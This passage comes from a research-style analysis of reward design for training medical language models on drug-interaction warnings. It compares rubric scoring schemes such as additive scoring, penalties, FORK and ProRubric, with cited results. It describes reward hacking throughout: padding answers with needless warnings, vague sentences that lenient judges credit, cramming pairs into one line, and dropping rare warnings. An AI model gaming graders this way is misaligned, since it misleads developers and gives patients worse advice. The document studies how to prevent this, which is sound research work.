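Three of the 20 interactions listed in the invented case need action, two severe and one moderate. Suppose the developer rewards only warnings about those three, with 10 points for each severe interaction and 3 for the moderate one, for a total of 23, and subtracts 1 point for every other warning.

| What the answer names | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The three pairs that need action | 23 | 100% |
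| Only the two severe pairs | 20 | 87% |
| All severe and moderate pairs | 23 − 5 = 18 | 78% |
| All 20 listed pairs | 23 − 17 = 6 | 26% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| All 28 pairs | 23 − 25 = −2 | −9% |
| Only the minor pairs | −12 | −52% |

The pharmacist's answer now ranks first. An answer that covers the severe interactions but misses the moderate one still scores far higher than the exhaustive list, which seems right because a patient has to read the answer.

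The table applies only if the model can tell which pairs need action. Khosravi and colleagues found that their untrained models made little use of the patient's profile. If that doesn't improve, a penalty for irrelevant warnings will only make the model warn less often, and it will drop needed warnings along with needless ones. Training can teach a model to use the profile only if the prompts contain the facts that determine whether a warning is needed and the score depends on those facts. For instance, the same two drugs could appear in one prompt for a patient with normal kidneys and in another for a patient with failing ones.

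### Rare dangers

Even a small penalty for irrelevant warnings can remove a warning that matters. Suppose a drug combination is dangerous for one in twenty patients like this one, and the record doesn't show which. If a needed severe warning earns 10 points and an irrelevant one loses 1, warning about the combination gains 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average and loses 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the model scores higher by leaving the warning out. With a penalty of 10, the model would score higher by leaving out any severe warning that was less than 50% likely to be needed.

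Current models already miss serious interactions, so under-warning deserves as much attention as over-warning. It may also be hard to reverse, because once a model stops mentioning a rare danger, later training has no warnings about it to reward.

A developer could give more points for warning about the most dangerous interactions. With 30 points for a relevant warning and a penalty of 1 for an irrelevant one, the probability of danger at which a warning is worthwhile falls to about 3%, and the model would mention the one-in-twenty danger again. Rewarding the model for asking about the fact that distinguishes the one patient at risk from the other nineteen would be better still.

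### Scores that stop at zero

Clipping the reward at zero would make the penalty for irrelevant warnings ineffective for the worst answers. In the invented case, naming all 28 pairs, naming only the twelve minor ones, and naming none would then all get the same score.

Raising the penalty makes this problem worse. With a penalty of 2, an answer that contains all three needed warnings drops to a score of zero at the twelfth needless one, so answers with 12, 15 and 17 needless warnings all score the same. If all eight sampled answers are in that range, the scores give GRPO no differences to train on, and the policy doesn't improve even though it is over-warning badly. A developer can avoid this by allowing negative scores during training, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the lists of warnings get shorter.

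Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, combine a minimum score with a different kind of penalty. They clip the rubric score between 0 and 1, then multiply it by

$$\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

where *Q* is the lowest of the judge's marks for relevance, coherence and concision. The multiplier runs from 0.5 to 1, so padding can halve a score but do no more.

That isn't enough to fix the invented case. Suppose the rubric still awards points for all 20 pairs, and the judge gives the exhaustive answer the worst possible *Q* and the selective answer the best. With equal weights, the exhaustive answer scores 0.50 and the selective one 0.15. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, the selective answer rises to 0.46, which is still lower than the exhaustive answer's score. Fan and Yoon designed their reward mainly to stop judges giving credit for missing content, so this result doesn't mean it fails at its intended task.

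### Charging for false content

The best-documented penalty in medical training charges for errors. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, asked three language models to propose criteria for each medical question and kept only those that all three supported. The judge then marked each criterion in one of three ways:

- correct, if the answer covered the point accurately (+1)
- missing, if it conveyed nothing useful about the point (0)
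- wrong, if it made a factual error about the point (−1)

Ordinary yes-or-no marking doesn't penalize guessing. With three marks (1 for a correct claim, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong claim), a claim with probability *q* of being right scores *q* − (1 − *q*) on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *q* is above 50%. This is the threshold formula with *w* and *c* both equal to 1, except that *q* is the probability that the claim is true, not that the patient needs to know it.

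Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model under each scheme, using the same 5,166 questions. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult HealthBench conversations, it scored 32.71 with two marks and 36.40 with three. Its answers were also shorter with three marks, averaging 4,738 tokens late in training compared with 5,223.

The gain of 3.69 points comes from one training run per scheme. Three evaluations of a later version of the model gave scores from 37.94 to 40.02, so the same model's score can vary by about two points between evaluations. The improvement is probably real, since scores on some other medical tests also rose, but its size is uncertain.

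This scheme would do little to reduce over-warning. An answer that lists all 20 interactions in the invented case contains no false statements, so it gets full marks if the criteria include all 20. If the criteria include only the three that matter, the other 17 warnings match no criterion and don't affect the score.

Zhu and colleagues also removed the criteria most likely to help. An auditing model rewrote or discarded any criterion that rewarded an answer for not mentioning something. This is reasonable, because an answer can earn such points by saying nothing at all, and a judge may misread a double negative. But it would also have eliminated a criterion such as "does not warn about the diclofenac gel".

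Every question still has one general criterion about appropriateness. A judge might withhold the points for it from a padded answer, which would then lose about a twelfth of the total score, no matter how many needless warnings it contained.

### Charging for everything that isn't needed

A developer can write criteria that penalise particular needless warnings, but a model can still give any warning left off the list without penalty. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria that check for the absence of something carry little of the weight. Ryu and colleagues tried giving such criteria more weight when training a model on medical rubrics. They also tried adding two general criteria, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. Neither change helped much.

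Their own method, FORK, reverses the default. It splits the answer into sentences, and a sentence counts in the answer's favour only if it is factually correct and contributes enough to some criterion. Sentences that address the same criterion share the credit, so repetition earns little. Precision is the share of sentences that pass, recall is the usual weighted coverage of the rubric, and the reward is their harmonic mean:

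$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each reward, and GPT-5.4 graded the results. The fourth column shows how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
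| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | n/a | 2,432 |
| Additive scoring | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK doubled precision and lowered recall by about three points. The judge still preferred its answers under a different set of instructions, at 84.8%.

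The general criterion about necessity probably failed because it is all or nothing. Once an answer contains one needless sentence, it has lost that point, and the next fifty are free. FORK charges for every needless sentence, though by a decreasing amount. In the invented case, if the only criteria are the three needed warnings and each warning takes one sentence, the first needless warning lowers the score from 100% to 86%. The seventeenth lowers it from 27.3% to 26.1%. (The final score is 6/23, exactly what the exhaustive answer gets with a charge of 1.)

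How a developer combines precision and recall affects how much the model leaves out. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average in place of the harmonic mean, precision rose by another 2.1 points but recall dropped from 32.5% to 26.2%. With a simple average, the model could make up for low recall by writing a few safe sentences. For drug interactions, the omissions could include warnings about severe ones.

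FORK is the best evidence that penalizing needless content works, but it relies entirely on the rubric to define which content is necessary. If a developer used all 20 listed interactions as criteria, FORK would count every one of those warnings as necessary and reward the exhaustive list. It would work as intended only after someone had marked which interactions matter for the patient.

It is also hard to judge whether a sentence is necessary. The study's candidate training judges agreed only moderately with stronger models on this, and agreed better on whether a sentence was true. The results come from one small policy model on general medical questions, and nobody has tried the method on drug-interaction warnings.

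### Vague sentences

A model that is penalized for the drug pairs it names can avoid the penalty by naming none. "Several of your medicines may interact, so check with your pharmacist" contains no pair to count, but it doesn't help the patient because it could apply to any of their medicines.

Such a sentence should earn no points either, but a lenient judge may give it some. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited for meeting a criterion and had another model delete the content the criterion required but keep the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. If a judge that lenient marked the invented case, one vague sentence could earn most of the 23 points at no risk.

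Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge give each criterion three marks, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest mark becomes the criterion's score. An interaction checker could apply a simpler version by giving credit only when both drugs and a recommended action appear in the answer.

The opposite trick is to cram many pairs into one sentence, for example by listing all eight medicines and adding "any of these may interact". A method that counts sentences would penalize those 28 warnings as one. In a simpler version of their method, Ryu and colleagues found that counting by line instead of by sentence made answers about a third longer. They don't say why, but a policy that put more into each line would produce that result. For interactions, it seems safer to count pairs.

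### Charging for length

Penalizing length is much easier than marking warnings, because a program can count characters. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test based on clinicians' real conversations with chatbots, adjusts its scores for length. According to *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system tuned for that test, an answer loses 0.0000294 for each character beyond 2,000. That is about 3 points out of 100 for every 1,000 extra characters.

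Adjusting for length can change results greatly when answers are very long. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (Heo, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model trained with additive scoring for 200 steps. The adjustment cut its score from 68.30 to 44.57 on HealthBench Professional and from 56.19 to 3.82 on HealthBench-Hard.

But a penalty at that rate would barely affect the invented case. Twenty warnings of 25 words each take roughly 3,000 characters, so the exhaustive answer would lose about 3 points. With severity weights and no other penalty, it would score 97%, against 46% for the selective answer. Each extra minor warning would add 2 points and lose less than half a point for length.

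A developer could increase the length penalty, but that would penalize a short, needless warning less than a long explanation the patient needs. The model could also keep all 20 warnings and shorten each to a pair of drug names, without advice on what to do.

*MDIA* shows the danger of aiming for answers that are too short. Among its 525 answers, those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they left out content the rubric required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The questions may have differed between these groups, so length may not explain the whole gap.

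Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, made a cleaner comparison by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same 406 clinical cases. Both models scored higher when they wrote more. Some of the extra text must have covered points in the physicians' criteria, and a penalty on length would have discouraged that useful text too.

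*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of grading in general, found that longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Length in that comparison reflected how much an answer covered. The study also compared two families of models, one of which wrote more than twice as much as the other. Their average scores were almost equal (0.875 for the shorter answers and 0.868 for the longer ones), and the difference in length was mostly a matter of writing style.

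GRPO compares answers from a single policy, so their style is probably similar, and longer answers will often be longer because they contain more. A length penalty would then push the policy to cover less.

Shorter answers also don't prove that training has avoided the problem. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that a medical model trained with rubrics wrote answers averaging 364 tokens, down from 683 before training. The researchers caution that shorter answers don't rule out shortcuts. A 364-token answer could still name 20 pairs of drugs.

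## Does grouping the criteria work better than adding them up?

Grouping the criteria works better than adding them up, at least for general medical advice. The best evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which kept the criteria the same and changed how the reward combined them. Models trained on grouped criteria made better decisions than models trained with additive scoring, but worse decisions than the untrained model. For drug interactions, grouping could stop a bare list of names from earning points. A model would still earn points by adding complete warnings that the patient doesn't need, unless the developer addresses them separately.

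### More coverage, worse decisions

The study tracks two HealthBench scores, each out of 100. Coverage is based on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is based on the physicians' consensus criteria about the main decision, and the researchers kept these criteria out of training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model that did not mark answers during training, assigns both scores.

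The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, three times with additive scoring. Average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. They repeated the training to see when appropriateness fell, and it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

In one answer from a model trained this way, the advice to call 911 comes only after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words. The answer could still meet a criterion that requires emergency advice, even though someone in an emergency might not read that far.

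Judges given no criteria also preferred the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts. The size of the decline after training therefore depends on the judge, but it appears with both.

### How ProRubric groups the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that missing penalties caused a similar decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the criteria, because a model that gets the main decision wrong can make up the lost points on easy, less important criteria. Its remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups before training. The same model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, ending with a failure clause that names something that voids the whole group.

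If *q* is 1 when an answer complies with a criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where *W* is the sum of the absolute weights of the criteria in group *k*. A single 0 makes the product 0, so the group earns nothing. In practice the judge reads the description and returns one verdict for the group.

The paper works through a question from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points, including 7 for describing whiplash or neck strain. ProRubric turns them into four groups:

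| Group | Points | One thing that voids it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | Presenting the situation as not urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Giving only harmless explanations |
| Tests to expect | 36 | Leaving out CT scans of both painful regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Using jargon without explaining it |

An answer that mentions whiplash earns 7 points for it under additive scoring, whatever else it contains, but earns nothing for it under ProRubric unless the rest of its account of possible causes is also good enough.

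### Testing the rewards before training

The researchers also checked what each reward encourages without training a model on it. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in several ways and measured how each reward changed. The middle column uses ProRubric's groups but keeps the original wording of the criteria and adds no failure clauses.

| Edit to the answer | Additive scoring | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric |
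|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Rewording changes every reward by about one point, so differences of that size may be noise. Under additive scoring, naming an item clearly raises the reward, while the needless test and the missing advice barely change it. An answer that dropped its key advice and named one more item would probably gain about six points.

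This is the closest test so far of the incentive to list interactions, because a checker that gives a point for each named pair rewards the same edit.

Grouping removes most of the reward for a bare name, and the failure clauses add a substantial penalty for the needless test. But deleting the key advice, which the method is supposed to protect, doesn't lower the score much under either kind of grouping. One likely reason is that a group that has already failed can't lose more points, and the untrained model's answers fail many criteria to begin with.

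The same test gave a different result on science questions, where the criteria require things like a derivation and naming an item earned no credit. Appropriateness, measured on a separate set of four general criteria, fell by 11.2 points in science and 28.9 in medicine. The domains differ in more than their rubrics, so the rubrics may not explain the whole gap. Still, criteria drawn from an interaction database would be much more like the medical criteria than the science ones.

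### Which changes helped?

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with different versions of the reward. Each result is an average of three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive scoring | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Additive, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Additive, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
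| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Every version that did not add up separate criteria beat additive scoring on both measures. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 38%. Shorter answers and new weights recovered almost none of it.

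The reweighting result is relevant to severity tiers because the new weights followed a similar idea. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and gave criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. That last group made up only 2.6% of the criteria, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger penalties.

In holistic scoring, the judge read the original checklist and gave the whole answer a mark from 1 to 10, with no groups or failure clauses. This matched ProRubric's result. Partial credit for each group also worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The evidence against adding up separate criteria is therefore stronger than the evidence for strict groups.

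The differences among the better versions are too small to rank them. ProRubric's three runs ranged from 34.5 to 39.8, so the apparent 2.3-point gain from failure clauses could be chance. When GPT-5.6-luna graded the answers, grouping with the original wording scored slightly higher than ProRubric (22.4 against 20.3). Additive scoring again did worse (14.4), and the untrained model again did better (33.7).

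The main result held for a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Its appropriateness was 29.5 with additive scoring, compared with 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the holistic score.

A developer could keep additive scoring and add one general criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did, and raised ProRubric's score from 36.8 to 43.1. The criterion had as much weight as an average ProRubric group, which may explain why it helped and the general criteria Ryu and colleagues tried did not. It is also nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, so some of the gain may come from training the model on what the test measures.

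### Why did every version stay below the untrained model?

ProRubric stops a model from making up for a missing criterion within a group, but it still adds up the groups' scores. In the car accident example, an answer that fails to recognise the emergency can score 174 out of 233, or 75%, by passing the other three groups. The possible causes are worth twice as much as the emergency because the original checklist had more points for them.

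Adding material also still raises the reward under grouped scoring. Answers averaged about 3,000 characters before training, 9,800 after training with ProRubric and 11,700 after training with additive scoring. In a small test on 35 medical answers, the researchers added relevant material that no criterion required, either at the end or within the text. The additive reward rose by about 40 points and ProRubric's by about 50. The sample is too small for a precise comparison, but it gives no sign that grouping discourages substantial extra material.

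The untrained model has an advantage on appropriateness because its answers are short and cautious, though they omit most of what the rubrics require. It is unclear whether ProRubric's fuller answers are better overall. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them over the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

Two other results suggest that developers can avoid so large a loss. Combining ProRubric with a moderate KL penalty gave an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5. This combination kept nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and lost only about six points of appropriateness. The same penalty with additive scoring left appropriateness at 27.9.

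Training the model to imitate good answers worked even better on these measures. The answers were released with the rubrics, and each was the highest-scoring of six under its rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. So a rubric can help choose examples even if it is harmful as an additive reward. However, the imitating model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, and Khosravi and colleagues' experience shows that imitation can also teach over-flagging if the examples encourage it.

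All of these results come from models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and no physician marked the trained models' answers. On an earlier set of physician-marked answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians almost as well as an average physician did (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure). The gap was wider on the criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, which could favour the method, though replacing them with another model's groups changed appropriateness by less than two points in one run.

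The study tested single answers, not whole conversations, so it couldn't measure whether a model would give better advice if it asked about kidney function before warning about a drug.

### Other ways to combine criteria

Some criteria make sense only if another one is met. Credit for good advice about an interaction, for example, should depend on whether the answer identified the right interaction. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) uses a language model to map these dependencies for each rubric. Its method, GEAR, then reduces a criterion's credit when a prerequisite is missing. The criterion keeps 60% of its credit if the missing prerequisite is weak, 20% if it is strong, and none if it determines whether the criterion applies at all.

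GEAR also takes the judge's uncertainty into account. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to the advice but only 0.5 to the identification of the interaction, which is a strong prerequisite. The advice then earns

$$0.9\times(0.5+0.5\times0.2)=0.54$$

Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with additive scoring and with hard gating, which removes all credit if a prerequisite fails. On 500 HealthBench conversations, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 after training with additive scoring, 54.6 with hard gating and 62.9 with GEAR.

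The hard gating result seems to conflict with the success of strict groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Lv and colleagues suggest that strict rules discard valid credit when the judge makes mistakes, and they used a small model as the judge in training. The two rules also differ, since hard gating follows individual dependencies while ProRubric voids a whole group. Strict rules may work only when the judge is accurate and the groups make sense.

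Lv and colleagues don't separate coverage from appropriateness, so GEAR's gain may not mean better decisions. People preferred its answers to those from additive scoring in 73% of decided comparisons, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medical content was right. GEAR also has a gap on over-warning, because a true but minor warning usually depends on nothing else and so would keep its full credit.

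A stricter rule sets the entire reward to zero if the answer fails an essential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule for questions about images. The full method beat ordinary training with checkable answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks, but it also changed several other parts of the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rule.

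The rule would fix one problem in the example of the invented patient with eight medicines. If the three warnings that need action counted as essential, an answer listing only the twelve minor interactions would score zero instead of 60%. But the exhaustive answer would still score 100%, because it includes all three. The selective answer would also pass, but would score only 15%.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep additive scoring but remove a random selection of criteria at each training step. This is meant to stop the model from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers to difficult HealthBench questions.

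Without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 after 240 steps and then declined, even as GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The stronger judge's score averaged 28.2 over steps 400 to 600. Dropping about half the criteria raised this average to 30.1 but left the peak almost the same, so dropout mainly slowed the late decline. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the average from 28.2 to 27.0. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

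Dropout wouldn't remove the incentive to list interactions. If it removes ten of the invented patient's 20 criteria, the exhaustive answer still meets all ten that remain, while the selective answer meets an average of 1.5, the same 15% as before.

Rewards that use graded marks instead of yes or no can create another imbalance. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that two criteria with equal weights can affect the reward unequally if the judge spreads its marks more widely on one of them. For example, a judge might give 0 or 1 for naming a drug pair but stay between 0.4 and 0.6 for whether the advice suits the patient. Naming the pair would then affect the reward five times as much. The paper proposes limiting each mark to a range based on the typical low and high marks for that criterion among the sampled answers.

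### A group for one pair of drugs

The same approach could be adapted to interaction warnings, although nobody appears to have tested it. For warfarin and ibuprofen, a group would count only if the answer

- names both drugs
- grades the interaction correctly
- says what this patient should do, such as avoiding ibuprofen and asking about acetaminophen

The failure clause would void the group if the answer buries a severe warning among minor ones.

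Grouping the criteria would change which part of the warning is most worth improving. Suppose a model names the pair 90% of the time, grades it correctly 60% of the time and gives the right action 30% of the time, and that these are independent. A small improvement in one part then raises the expected score in proportion to the chance that the other two are right. That chance is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, for naming the pair, and 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, for giving the right action. If the criteria were added up with equal weights, the same improvement in any part would raise the score by the same amount.

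We can use the invented patient to test whether the groups would prevent over-warning. A severe interaction is worth 10 points, a moderate one 3 and a minor one 1. The developer could write a group for every listed pair or only for the three that need action.

| Answer | Groups for all 20 listed pairs | Groups for the three that need action |
|---|---|---|
| The three needed warnings, complete | 23/50 (46%) | 23/23 (100%) |
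| All 20 pairs, names only | 0% | 0% |
| All 20 warnings, complete, severe ones first | 50/50 (100%) | 23/23 (100%) |
| All 20 warnings, complete, severe ones buried | 30/50 (60%) | 3/23 (13%) |

Grouping the criteria stops the model from earning points with bare names. But if every listed pair has a group, the exhaustive answer outscores the selective one even when the failure clause voids both severe warnings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same weakness in ProRubric, where adding material still raised the score because the groups were summed. A model could also avoid the failure clause by putting the severe warnings first.

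Writing groups only for the needed warnings removes the long list's advantage, but the long list can still tie with the short one. A broader failure clause could void a group once the answer contains, say, three needless warnings, but a fourth would not lower the score further. A deduction for each needless warning would still be necessary to make the short list score higher every time.

Another option is to put all three needed warnings into one group that also forbids needless ones. Only the selective answer would then score anything, but the model might rarely produce it. If the model got each warning right half the time, and never added a needless one, one answer in eight would pass. About a third of the time, all eight sampled answers would fail, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. In ProRubric, merging the groups into one gave identical rewards to about two thirds of the sets of sampled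 answers.

Rubric designers often advise against bundling requirements in this way. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats it as a defect when one scored item combines several requirements without partial credit. But if each part of a drug-pair group earned a third of the points, answers would again earn points for only naming the pair. Partial credit should start only when the answer recommends an action that suits the patient.

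The judge's mistakes also matter more with groups, because one wrong verdict can award all the points. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often accept a criterion when only part of it is met. Checking the parts of each warning separately and having a program combine the results would be safer. The program could also match the drug names and the severity label, leaving the judge to decide whether the action suits the patient and whether the severe warnings are easy to find.
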